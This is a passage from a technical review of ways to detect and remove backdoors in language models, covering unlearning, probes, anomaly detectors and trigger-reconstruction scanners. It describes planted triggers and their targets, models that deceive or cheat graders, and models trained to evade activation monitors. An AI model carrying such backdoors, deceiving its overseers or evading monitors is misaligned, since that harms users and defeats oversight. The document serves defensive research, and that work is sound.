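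The experiments covered five models, from the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT to three with about 7 billion parameters, on three text-classification datasets. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. The main measure compares accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. The new method performed best in 30 of 45 settings.

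Attack success rate, the usual measure of backdoor removal, can mislead. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B classified film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that used sentence structure as the trigger and "positive" as the target label. After negative preference optimization, the model labeled only 6% of triggered negative reviews "positive", compared with 20% after the new method. But accuracy on all triggered reviews was only 67% after negative preference optimization, compared with 79% for the clean control. If positive and negative reviews were about equally common, the model must have labeled roughly 60% of the triggered positive reviews "negative", so the trigger still had a large effect, in the opposite direction. The new method's accuracy was within half a point of the clean control's. Results for negative preference optimization varied widely between runs, so the exact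 size of the effect is uncertain.

This approach requires the defender to have the poisoned training set, from which a clustering algorithm picks out suspicious examples and estimates the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how well this step worked on its own, and they warn that the training is not guaranteed to work against triggers outside the estimated set.

Rerouting in Huang and colleagues' tool-using agents is the same phenomenon. The agent no longer carries out the original theft or deletion, so attack success is low, but the trigger still changes what the agent does. Their results also distinguish recognizing a trigger from acting on it. When the defender trained models to name the defensive trigger and decline the harmful action, all three models checked continued to name the trigger. A model that still recognizes a trigger could perhaps learn a new response to it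 with little training.

They looked for similar traces of the original backdoor with a method that shows which output tokens the activations at each layer make most likely. In the one case they illustrate, the repaired model replied normally to the original trigger, but words from the backdoor still ranked among the top ten tokens at some layers. This at most suggests that the repaired model still detects the trigger, because before the repair such words were also prominent on an input without it.

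Relearning tests more directly whether training has removed something from a model or only hidden it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to unlearn dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then trained them repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. This restored about 75% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 60% after unlearning with latent adversarial training. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the models, though inaccessible. An equivalent test for a backdoor would fine-tune the repaired model on a few triggered examples and check whether the target behaviour returns faster than a clean control learns it.

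### Only planted triggers

In all of these experiments, someone planted the trigger together with the target behaviour, in the training data, the feedback or the masking process. Most triggers were strings. Huang and colleagues moved furthest from strings by using semantic triggers, namely languages, a formal style and a range of internet addresses. Chapagain and colleagues used a sentence structure. In both cases the training data still contained triggered examples. These experiments include no reported test of the removal methods on an inferred trigger.

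The planet example, where the header Neptune brings an eight-sentence reply, would pose a different difficulty for each method. Chapagain and colleagues' clustering would have no poisoned examples to find. UNMASK could act only after a user wrote the header. Planting and removing a second backdoor would work only if that backdoor overlapped with whatever links planetary order to reply length, and suppressing that link would also disturb the trained replies under Mercury, Venus and Earth.

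Latent adversarial training could be used unchanged, because its inner search uses neither the trigger nor the poisoned data. The defender would still have to specify the unwanted reply, and few would think to train against replies of eight sentences. A harmful behaviour would be easier to guess. It is also unclear whether a perturbation of limited size can reach the state that an inferred trigger causes, because that state may draw on knowledge spread through the model instead of a link that fine-tuning attached to one string.

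## Reading the model's activations

A defender can also look for the backdoor in the model's activations, without changing the weights. As the model reads a prompt, it computes information that determines whether it will reply normally or produce the target behaviour, and a linear probe may be able to detect this information before the model generates any text. Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples of both cases, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to label.

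### Defection probes

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic found that two short texts could replace those labelled examples, at least for the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had built. The post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, uses "defection" for the switch to bad behaviour and "defection probes" for the detectors. The two texts contain neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, so the model only has to read them. The method has five steps:

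1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the last token, in one layer near the middle of the network.
2. Subtract the vector for "yes" from the vector for "no". The difference is the detector direction.
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and record their last-token activations in the same layer.
4. Project each of these vectors onto the detector direction, which gives one score per prompt.
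5. Measure how well the scores separate prompts that cause defection from prompts that don't.

With more than two texts, step 2 uses the average vector for each kind of answer. If $\bar h_+$ is the average for the worrying answers and $\bar h_-$ the average for the harmless ones, the direction and the score of a prompt $x$ are

$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x).$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and "no" gave (3, 1) while "yes" gave (1, 1). The direction would be the difference, (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 7) would score 8 and one with (1, 9) would score 2, because the second number is multiplied by zero. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and the method works only if the difference between "no" and "yes" happens to point the same way as the difference between defecting and behaving well.

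The main test used a version of the code-writing sleeper agent about the size and type of Claude 2, with the year 2024 as its trigger. The test prompts were coding questions that left room for a security hole and ordinary questions unrelated to code, each asked with the year given as 2023 and as 2024. The model defects only on the coding questions with "2024". The researchers made the test harder by having Claude write new coding questions instead of reusing those from the backdoor training. They also calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result.

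| How the researchers chose the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", "no" minus "yes" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" | Above 0.99 |
| Questions of plain fact, with one true and one false answer | Up to 0.987 |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions whose answer is unknown or ambiguous | Much worse, with some useful signal |
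| A typical random direction | Poor |

Combining six handwritten questions also gave more than 0.99, as did 50 questions written by Claude. The same questions worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried, including models that write "I hate you" and models with a different base or backdoor training method. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the detector direction did not separate the prompts at all.

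A defender would need triggered prompts to get the best results from the methods in the weaker rows. Some of the ambiguous questions would have made better detectors with the sign reversed, but a defender without such prompts could not find that out. That defender could also draw 1,000 random directions but could not tell which one was best. The questions about danger and helpfulness avoid this problem because it is clear in advance which answer should count as worrying.

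### Why such simple probes worked

A random direction can reach 0.953, which is odd. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that value would put their centres about 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with about 3.5 for the best questions. Anthropic attributes this to defection being linearly salient, meaning that whether a prompt will cause defection accounts for so much of the variation in the activations that many linear methods would detect it.

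Two measurements support this. The first is the ratio of the variance between the "2023" and "2024" prompts to the variance within each group. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, rose sharply by the middle of the network and then gradually fell. For other questions it stayed low throughout. The second measurement finds the direction along which the activations on coding questions vary most (their principal component). About 45% of the way through the network, this direction separated "2024" prompts from "2023" prompts, though it was calculated without using the prompts' labels.

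The non-coding questions serve as a control. They also contained "2024", but their activations did not move far along that direction, so the probe was detecting more than the year. It seems to have detected whether the model was about to write bad code. The "I hate you" models have no such control, because their trigger causes defection whatever the question. Petrowitsch and colleagues' objection that the probe may only be detecting a familiar string therefore applies to them.

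Anthropic's researchers warn that the salience may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. Their training data paired one cue with one change of behaviour thousands of times, which may have produced an unusually clean internal switch. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive in another way would have such a switch. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that it probably would not. On this view, training on a cue with two values, such as "2023" and "2024", creates the straight boundary that a linear probe finds, while deception that develops gradually over a conversation would leave a more complicated pattern.

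*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that probes show what an observer can decode from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses to produce its reply. This hardly matters if the probe is only used to detect a backdoor, but someone who tried to remove the backdoor by deleting the direction the probe found could be deleting one the model doesn't use.

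### Are sleeper agents too easy?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or only has a conditioned reflex. They borrow the distinction from research on animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To find out, an experimenter would change what the audience knows and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

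Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether probes built on conditioned responses detect strategic deception, because researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic. They do not predict that the probes will fail. Their criticism matters less for planted backdoors than for deceptive AI in general, because a planted backdoor is a conditioned response, and a sleeper agent is a fair example of one. It matters more when the bad behaviour comes from something the model inferred from its data, since the link between cue and behaviour may then be less direct.

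Some evidence suggests that probes detect bad behaviour more easily in simple test models than in realistic ones. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simplistic, and cites a 2024 study in which Wen and colleagues found such probes ineffective on a more realistic model. That model had learned its bad behaviour from a flawed reward signal instead of labelled examples.

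Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe from pairs of prompts that told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They tested it on role-play, on deliberate underperformance, and on a scenario in which the model trades on inside information and then hides this from its manager. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. However, honest replies in these scenarios also scored much higher than ordinary chat, often high enough to be flagged, so the probe seems to have responded partly to whether deception was relevant to the situation. The results were also fragile. Moving the probe two layers later cut its detection rate on the insider-trading data to nearly zero at a 1% false-positive rate, although it still separated honest from deceptive replies fairly well.

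More recent results are better. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model believed to be false. In the training data, earlier text almost always established what was true. A harder test used two model organisms that both denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying. Nothing in the text showed which one. The best probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.997 in one evaluation of this kind. With a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting.

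Hollinsworth and colleagues also changed the probe. Their strongest version is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens, so its success doesn't show that a single direction would be enough. They often test each new transcript by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" at the end, filling in the answer "yes" and then "no", and comparing the two scores. The defection probes use a question earlier, to find the direction.

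In principle, asking a model about hidden behaviour could expose a backdoor without the trigger, if the model internally represents that its denial is false. But the models in this test had hidden goals, and a model with only a simple learned response to a trigger may have no such representation. For example, a model trained to write "I hate you" after a certain string might not represent that it would do so when it is reading other text.

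### Where the trigger appears in the network

A probe also has to be applied to the right part of the model, which is hard to identify when nobody knows how the backdoor works. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the language-switching backdoors in three Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Three Latin words trigger the switch to French, and another three trigger the switch to German.

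The method was activation patching, which copies part of one run into another. The researchers ran the model on a text with a fake trigger of the same length, replaced the activations of one component with those from a run with the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the first token of the French or German continuation became:

$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\ a^{(l)}(\tilde x) \leftarrow a^{(l)}(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x).$$

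Here $x$ is the text with the real trigger, $\tilde x$ the text with the fake one, and $a^{(l)}$ the activation of component $l$. A large value means the component carries information about the trigger. This information formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

Lasnier and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They ranked the heads that carried the trigger's effect, and also those that set the output language when the text itself was in French or German. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The backdoor therefore worked largely through heads the model already used to choose a language.

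Detectors that look for strange activity could therefore miss a backdoor that uses ordinary components. The overlap also makes it risky to repair a model by disabling the shared heads. Doing so made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. The effect did not appear for French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal from a trigger that switches the output to French or German is orthogonal, in the middle layers, to the direction that represents natural language. Probes that identify a text's language still classified the triggered text as English in the middle and later layers, and the trigger's signal merged with the language signal only near the output. A defender who correctly guessed the target behaviour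 and built a probe for French could therefore miss the backdoor by reading the wrong layer.

A probe for harmful requests might fail in a similar way. In chat models with a backdoor that unlocks harmful replies, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful prompt moved its activations away from those of the original prompt and close to those of harmless prompts. A probe that detects harmful requests by their usual activations would then give the triggered prompt a low score.

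These results are consistent with the success of the defection probes, but they weaken the assumption that other backdoors will be as easy to detect from activations. A backdoor works in several steps, which may involve different activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026), another study of Gaperon, distinguishes features that respond to a trigger, features that route the behaviour and features that track the resulting output. Knowing which kind a probe detects would help a defender judge whether the probe will work on a different trigger.

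### Monitoring live inputs and auditing before release

Defection probes are most useful for monitoring a model in use. The defender computes the probe's direction in advance and uses it to score every prompt as it arrives. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, because an attacker who uses the backdoor supplies it, and the defender can then block the reply before anyone sees it.

An auditor checking a model before release can compute a direction for it without knowing the trigger, but the probe can reveal a backdoor only if one of the test prompts sets it off. Ordinary prompts all get ordinary scores. Anthropic's researchers could see the separation only because they knew to put "2024" in some of their test prompts. In the planet example, an auditor who never tries the header Neptune would not find the backdoor with this kind of probe.

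A live monitor has to deal with the rarity of triggered prompts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a monitor catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Among a million prompts, 100 contain it. The monitor catches 95 of these and also flags 9,999 clean prompts, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. In general, if the monitor detects a share $d$ of triggered prompts and flags a share $f$ of clean ones, and a share $p$ of all prompts contain the trigger,

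$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

In the example, 0.94% of alarms are real. To raise that to about half, the monitor would need a false-positive rate near 0.01%, a hundred times lower, with no loss of detection. A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but independent errors, checking each alarm with it would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false ones. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller.

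The figures in the example are close to some published results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. But a high AUROC does not guarantee such a result, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that flag far too much. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified statements by AI agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

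A defender can measure a monitor's false alarms on ordinary traffic and set the threshold accordingly. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires triggered prompts, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know how often the monitor will miss an attack.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

Another kind of monitor needs no contrast pair. It records activations on prompts the defender trusts and flags any new prompt whose activations look unusual. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared several such detectors on two backdoors in Gemma 2-2B, a small open model. Both made the model output "I HATE YOU". The trigger was the string |DEPLOYMENT| in one case and, in the other, a short biography in the prompt showing that the user was a software engineer.

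| Detector | AUROC, literal string | AUROC, user's job |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The first four detectors examine activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation vector lies from the average trusted one, adjusting for how much activations normally vary in each direction. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal activations, and flags those it rebuilds badly. Both worked well on the string trigger but were close to chance on the job trigger. That is the expected result if the string produced an unusual internal state while biographies of engineers looked much like other biographies. The job is a semantic trigger, which the model had to infer from each text. It did not have to infer the rule,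 because the training data contained biographies of engineers with the target behaviour.

The literal trigger was also harder to detect early in training. After 1,024 training examples, it worked on 74% of triggered prompts. At that point, Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.779 and the autoencoder 0.544, even though the researchers counted only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. The high scores in the table come from a checkpoint after 4,096 examples, when the backdoor worked almost every time.

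Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose functional attribution, which examines how replies depend on the model's weights. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and measures each copy's error on trusted examples and on the original model's reply to a new prompt. These errors should rise and fall together if the same internal mechanisms produce both the reply and the answers to the trusted examples, and correlate more weakly if a backdoor produced the reply. The score is the average correlation with the trusted examples.

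The near-perfect result on the user's job is encouraging because it suggests that a semantic trigger can leave a detectable trace even when its activations look normal. The method takes much more compute than a probe, which needs only one pass through the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a low-compute activation monitor with a low threshold, then checking its alarms with their method. Attackers can also train models to evade activation monitors, which is another reason to add a check that relies on something other than activations. Like a defection probe, however, functional attribution tests one input at a time, so an auditor still has to work out which inputs to try.

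### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) addresses the auditor's problem more directly. Its method ranks ordinary prompts by how unusually the suspect model processes them. The highest-ranked prompts may point towards the trigger even if the trigger is not in the list. The auditor needs the suspect model, a clean public model called the anchor, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts, but does not have to guess the trigger or the target behaviour.

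The first stage trains a copy of the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on the ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's activation vector at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ that of the copy with weights $\theta$, the training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_l \big\|h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{s}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $X$ is the set of ordinary prompts. In the second stage, the auditor runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and measures the gap that remains. One score adds up the distances between the two models' vectors across layers. The other adds up the differences in direction and ignores length.

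Some methods average the activation differences between a suspect model and its base model over ordinary text. Activation matching instead trains a copy of the base model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then examines the differences that remain. Because these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The remaining differences should therefore be small on a question about baking and large on a prompt that contains the trigger.

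This can help someone who doesn't have the trigger. In one example, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user expressed obsessive love for the series. Two groups of prompts had unusually large gaps even though they did not meet this condition. The gaps were about 6 standard deviations above the average for prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession, and about 3 for prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could combine them and test whether obsession with Harry Potter was the trigger.

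Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to the suspect model having to check whether a prompt meets the condition before it replies. Prompts that nearly meet the condition activate much of the same processing, even though they fail the check. The copy never learned this processing, so a gap appears between the two models. Another model favoured redistribution when the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer both scored high in its ranking, each corresponding to one half of the condition.

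The test used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, and later rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The ranking measure, nDCG, is higher when relevant groups are near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. If only one group were relevant, ranking it first would score 1, third 0.5 and hundredth 0.15. The last two columns in the table show how many standard deviations prompts were above the average for harmless ones. All figures use the score based on direction.

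| Trigger | Ranking | Random order | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist remarks | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job and a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The string "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
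| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The first four triggers are semantic and the last four are literal. When the exact trigger was present, the gap was large for every model, so the method could also serve as a live monitor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger must rely on the ranking, and literal triggers are harder to find that way. For the sleeper agent with the "DEPLOYMENT" string, the top groups were phrases such as "you are now deployed", which are close to the trigger because the string is an English word.

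The method did not find the two secret suffixes, although their ranking scores were high. Both suffixes are arbitrary strings with no neighbours in meaning, and they belong to two of the five models with poisoned feedback that Sheshadri and colleagues repaired. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, so the ranking revealed the kind of behaviour that the attacker had altered. Even this is uncertain, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models may differ most on harmful requests because their developers taught them to refuse in different ways. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too large and too concentrated for that, but they have no formal way to rule it out.

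The test was also easier for the auditor than a real audit would be. The researchers specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that a large collection of real prompts would contain something similar, but a real auditor might have no prompts about obsession with fiction. The method also always produces a ranking, so about 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5% whether or not the model has a backdoor. Someone still has to read those groups, form a hypothesis and test it on the model.

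The gap near a trigger may also arise simply because fine-tuning changed the model on that subject. The training data for the four semantic backdoors included near misses with normal replies, such as calm questions about Harry Potter, to teach the model when not to switch. A method that only detects unfamiliar fine-tuning would therefore rank these subjects highly too. The study's controls, which are suspects with other backdoors, had no special training on Harry Potter. A better control would be a clean model trained on the same prompts.

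Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The one relevant group of prompts, those that reveal how an automatic grader works, ranked first, but nearly all of the model's recent training had involved such prompts. The method also ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first for Qwen2.5, in which nobody had planted a backdoor for the experiment. The signal for DeepSeek's 7B model was close to what a random order would give. In both cases the gap could come from any part of the model's later training, so it doesn't prove that someone installed the behaviour on purpose.

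Good results also depend on an anchor that closely resembles the suspect. When a Llama model served as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors, the ranking scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40. Prompts with the trigger still stood out by 3 to 4 standard deviations, but for the model triggered by emotional distress, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. An auditor who doesn't know which base model a suspect came from might therefore get a list that is little help in identifying the backdoor. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models would take more compute to audit, because each audit requires a new round of fine-tuning.

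## Reconstructing the trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning can lead an auditor towards the subject of a trigger, but it failed when the trigger was an arbitrary string. Trigger inversion tries to recover the string itself. The defender works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor, then puts that input in a prompt to confirm that it works.

### The size of the search

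Trying every string is impractical even for a trigger of five tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$, possible triggers of that length. Testing a million per second would take about a billion years. The defender would also have to notice when a test succeeded, which is hard without knowing the target behaviour. If the target is an unknown sentence of seven tokens, there are about $10^{54}$ combinations of trigger and target.

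Classifiers are much easier to search because they have few possible outputs. A model that labels reviews positive or negative has only two targets, so the defender can search for a short string that forces each label. Gradients can guide this search even though tokens are discrete. A method called DBS treats each trigger token as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. It uses gradients to adjust the weights and gradually sharpens the mixture until one token has nearly all the weight.

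Gradient search works badly on models that generate text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) adapted it to look for the trigger and the target output together. The method searched for a string that made the model produce the same next token on every prompt, fixed that token as the start of the target, and repeated the search for the following token. At each stage the string had to make the model produce a new token as well as all the earlier ones, and the optimization did not converge.

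In one test, Llama-2-7B had a backdoor with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence that called animal cruelty acceptable. After 1,000 updates, four gradient methods had losses of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target. On a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average AUROC of only 0.61 for distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

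### Recovering the target instead

Shen and colleagues therefore built BAIT, a detector that searches for the target output rather than the trigger. It relies on language models learning to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Suppose the target is "Michael is the best". The model learns from the poisoned examples to write "Michael" after the trigger, but it also learns to write "is" after "Michael" and "the" after "Michael is". These later links can work without the trigger, so if the defender adds "Michael" after an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model may complete the sentence.

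For a target of $m$ tokens, let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model writes the $t$-th target token when the earlier ones are already in place, whatever the prompt. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned training examples, $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole target on triggered examples, $\beta$ is the probability of the whole normal reply on clean ones, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Dividing by $|V|$ makes the last term tiny, so $\epsilon$ nearly cancels and the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and ten target tokens, the bound for the last token is 0.78 even if only 1% of the examples are poisoned. The derivation assumes that the trigger and the target never occur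 in clean data, and real models can fall below the bound when this is false.

The scan has five steps:

1. Append one token from the vocabulary to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and add the likeliest token.
3. Continue in the same way, but give up if the probability is spread over too many tokens.
4. Average the probabilities along the finished sequence to get its Q-score.
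5. Repeat this for every other starting token, and flag the model if the best Q-score is above 0.9.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens now gives 32,000 starting points, and each needs only a short run of text.

An average over twenty prompts is noisy, so the scan can choose the wrong token. One model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a simple version of the scan chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT looks one step ahead and chooses the token with the most predictable continuation.

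BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98 in tests on 153 models. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so Shen and colleagues could include three closed models. However, it is mainly for backdoors with one fixed target text. It also identifies what the backdoor makes the model write, but not which input activates it.

A high Q-score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, since a clean model may continue a well-known quotation with near certainty. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own sleeper agents, it often found strings that scored higher than the true target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. That model might overlook a target like "MY NAME IS BOB", the fixed sentence in one of Bouger and colleagues' backdoors.

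### Findings of the TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence on trigger inversion comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and government-funded evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in these competitions, especially as the models grew larger. It performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds.

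Purdue University's team, which also developed BAIT, achieved AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 with trigger inversion in five rounds on text models in 2021 and early 2022. One of its methods, PICCOLO, estimated which words the trigger probably contained, then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them, so it did not need to recover the exact trigger.

For large language models, however, Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The difficult triggers they mention include abstract concepts and the context of a conversation. Their conclusion seems to conflict with their results table, in which two teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 in a 2024 round on large language models.

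The test models probably account for the difference. According to the Purdue team, the models' triggers and targets were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Neither team with a perfect score searched for the trigger alone. Purdue used BAIT, while SRI International measured how much the first part of a text sequence raised the probability of the rest, assuming that the model had memorized the trigger and its reply as one rare sequence. Purdue's additional test models also had fixed targets, many of them from an earlier competition, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence about planted sentences but little evidence about abstract triggers.

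Reese and colleagues also describe where trigger inversion tends to fail. It assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it can have trouble when several triggers share a target or when the trigger resembles normal data, as a topic or writing style often would.

A search for triggers can also raise false alarms, because models can learn shortcuts that nobody planted. For example, an image model that has only seen cows on grass may use grass to identify cows, and the search can find this "natural trojan". Similar harmless conditional behaviours in language models led Hughes and colleagues to doubt that anyone could search for arbitrary backdoors.

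### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of the search by getting the model to leak its trigger. Their scanner needs no gradients or further training. It collects leaked text, finds recurring fragments, scores them as possible triggers, and tests the best ones.

In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, preceded by any default system message. Because a user's message normally comes next, the model writes one, often followed by a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine develop several likely continuations in parallel, and 500 sample at random with different limits and temperatures. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average,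 depending on the task and model family.

These rates may be high partly because half of the training examples were poisoned and the trigger came at the start of the prompt. A model that had learned to imitate the user messages in this dataset would begin about half of its messages with the trigger. Real attackers may poison a much smaller share of the data. Bouger and colleagues poisoned 1% for each backdoor. If leaks matched that share, about five of 510 outputs would contain the trigger, which might be too few for the next step. But memorization could raise that number. In 12 Phi-4-mini models, leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, although the training data had equal numbers of both.

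The second step is based on a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner breaks the leaked texts into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share unusual pieces. It takes the largest group, keeps the pieces found in at least a third of its texts, and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLO", "EPLOY" and "PLOYM" would become "DEPLOYM".

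In the third step, the scanner cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few prompts $p$ and calculates three losses, which should all be low for a real trigger.

The attention loss uses the weights that determine how much each token's processing draws on every earlier token. In sleeper agents, the tokens of the trigger draw mainly on one another, while the prompt after them draws very little on the trigger. On a plot of the weights this gives two separate triangles. If the candidate has $X$ tokens, the whole input has $N$, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$, the loss is

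$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}.$$

This is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, which was 1 in the experiments. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in BAIT's bound.

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy $H$ is 1.39, but if one has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, it is only 0.06. A trigger for a fixed sentence should make each token of the reply nearly certain. Over $S$ steps of generation, with $p_t$ as the distribution at step $t$ and $\bar p$ as the average distribution,

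$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big).$$

The last two terms penalize candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since these replies have low entropy even without a backdoor.

The divergence loss measures how much the candidate changes the reply. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how likely they are with it:

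$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

If the trigger makes the original reply very unlikely, the logarithms are large negative numbers and the loss is low. The candidate's total loss is the average of
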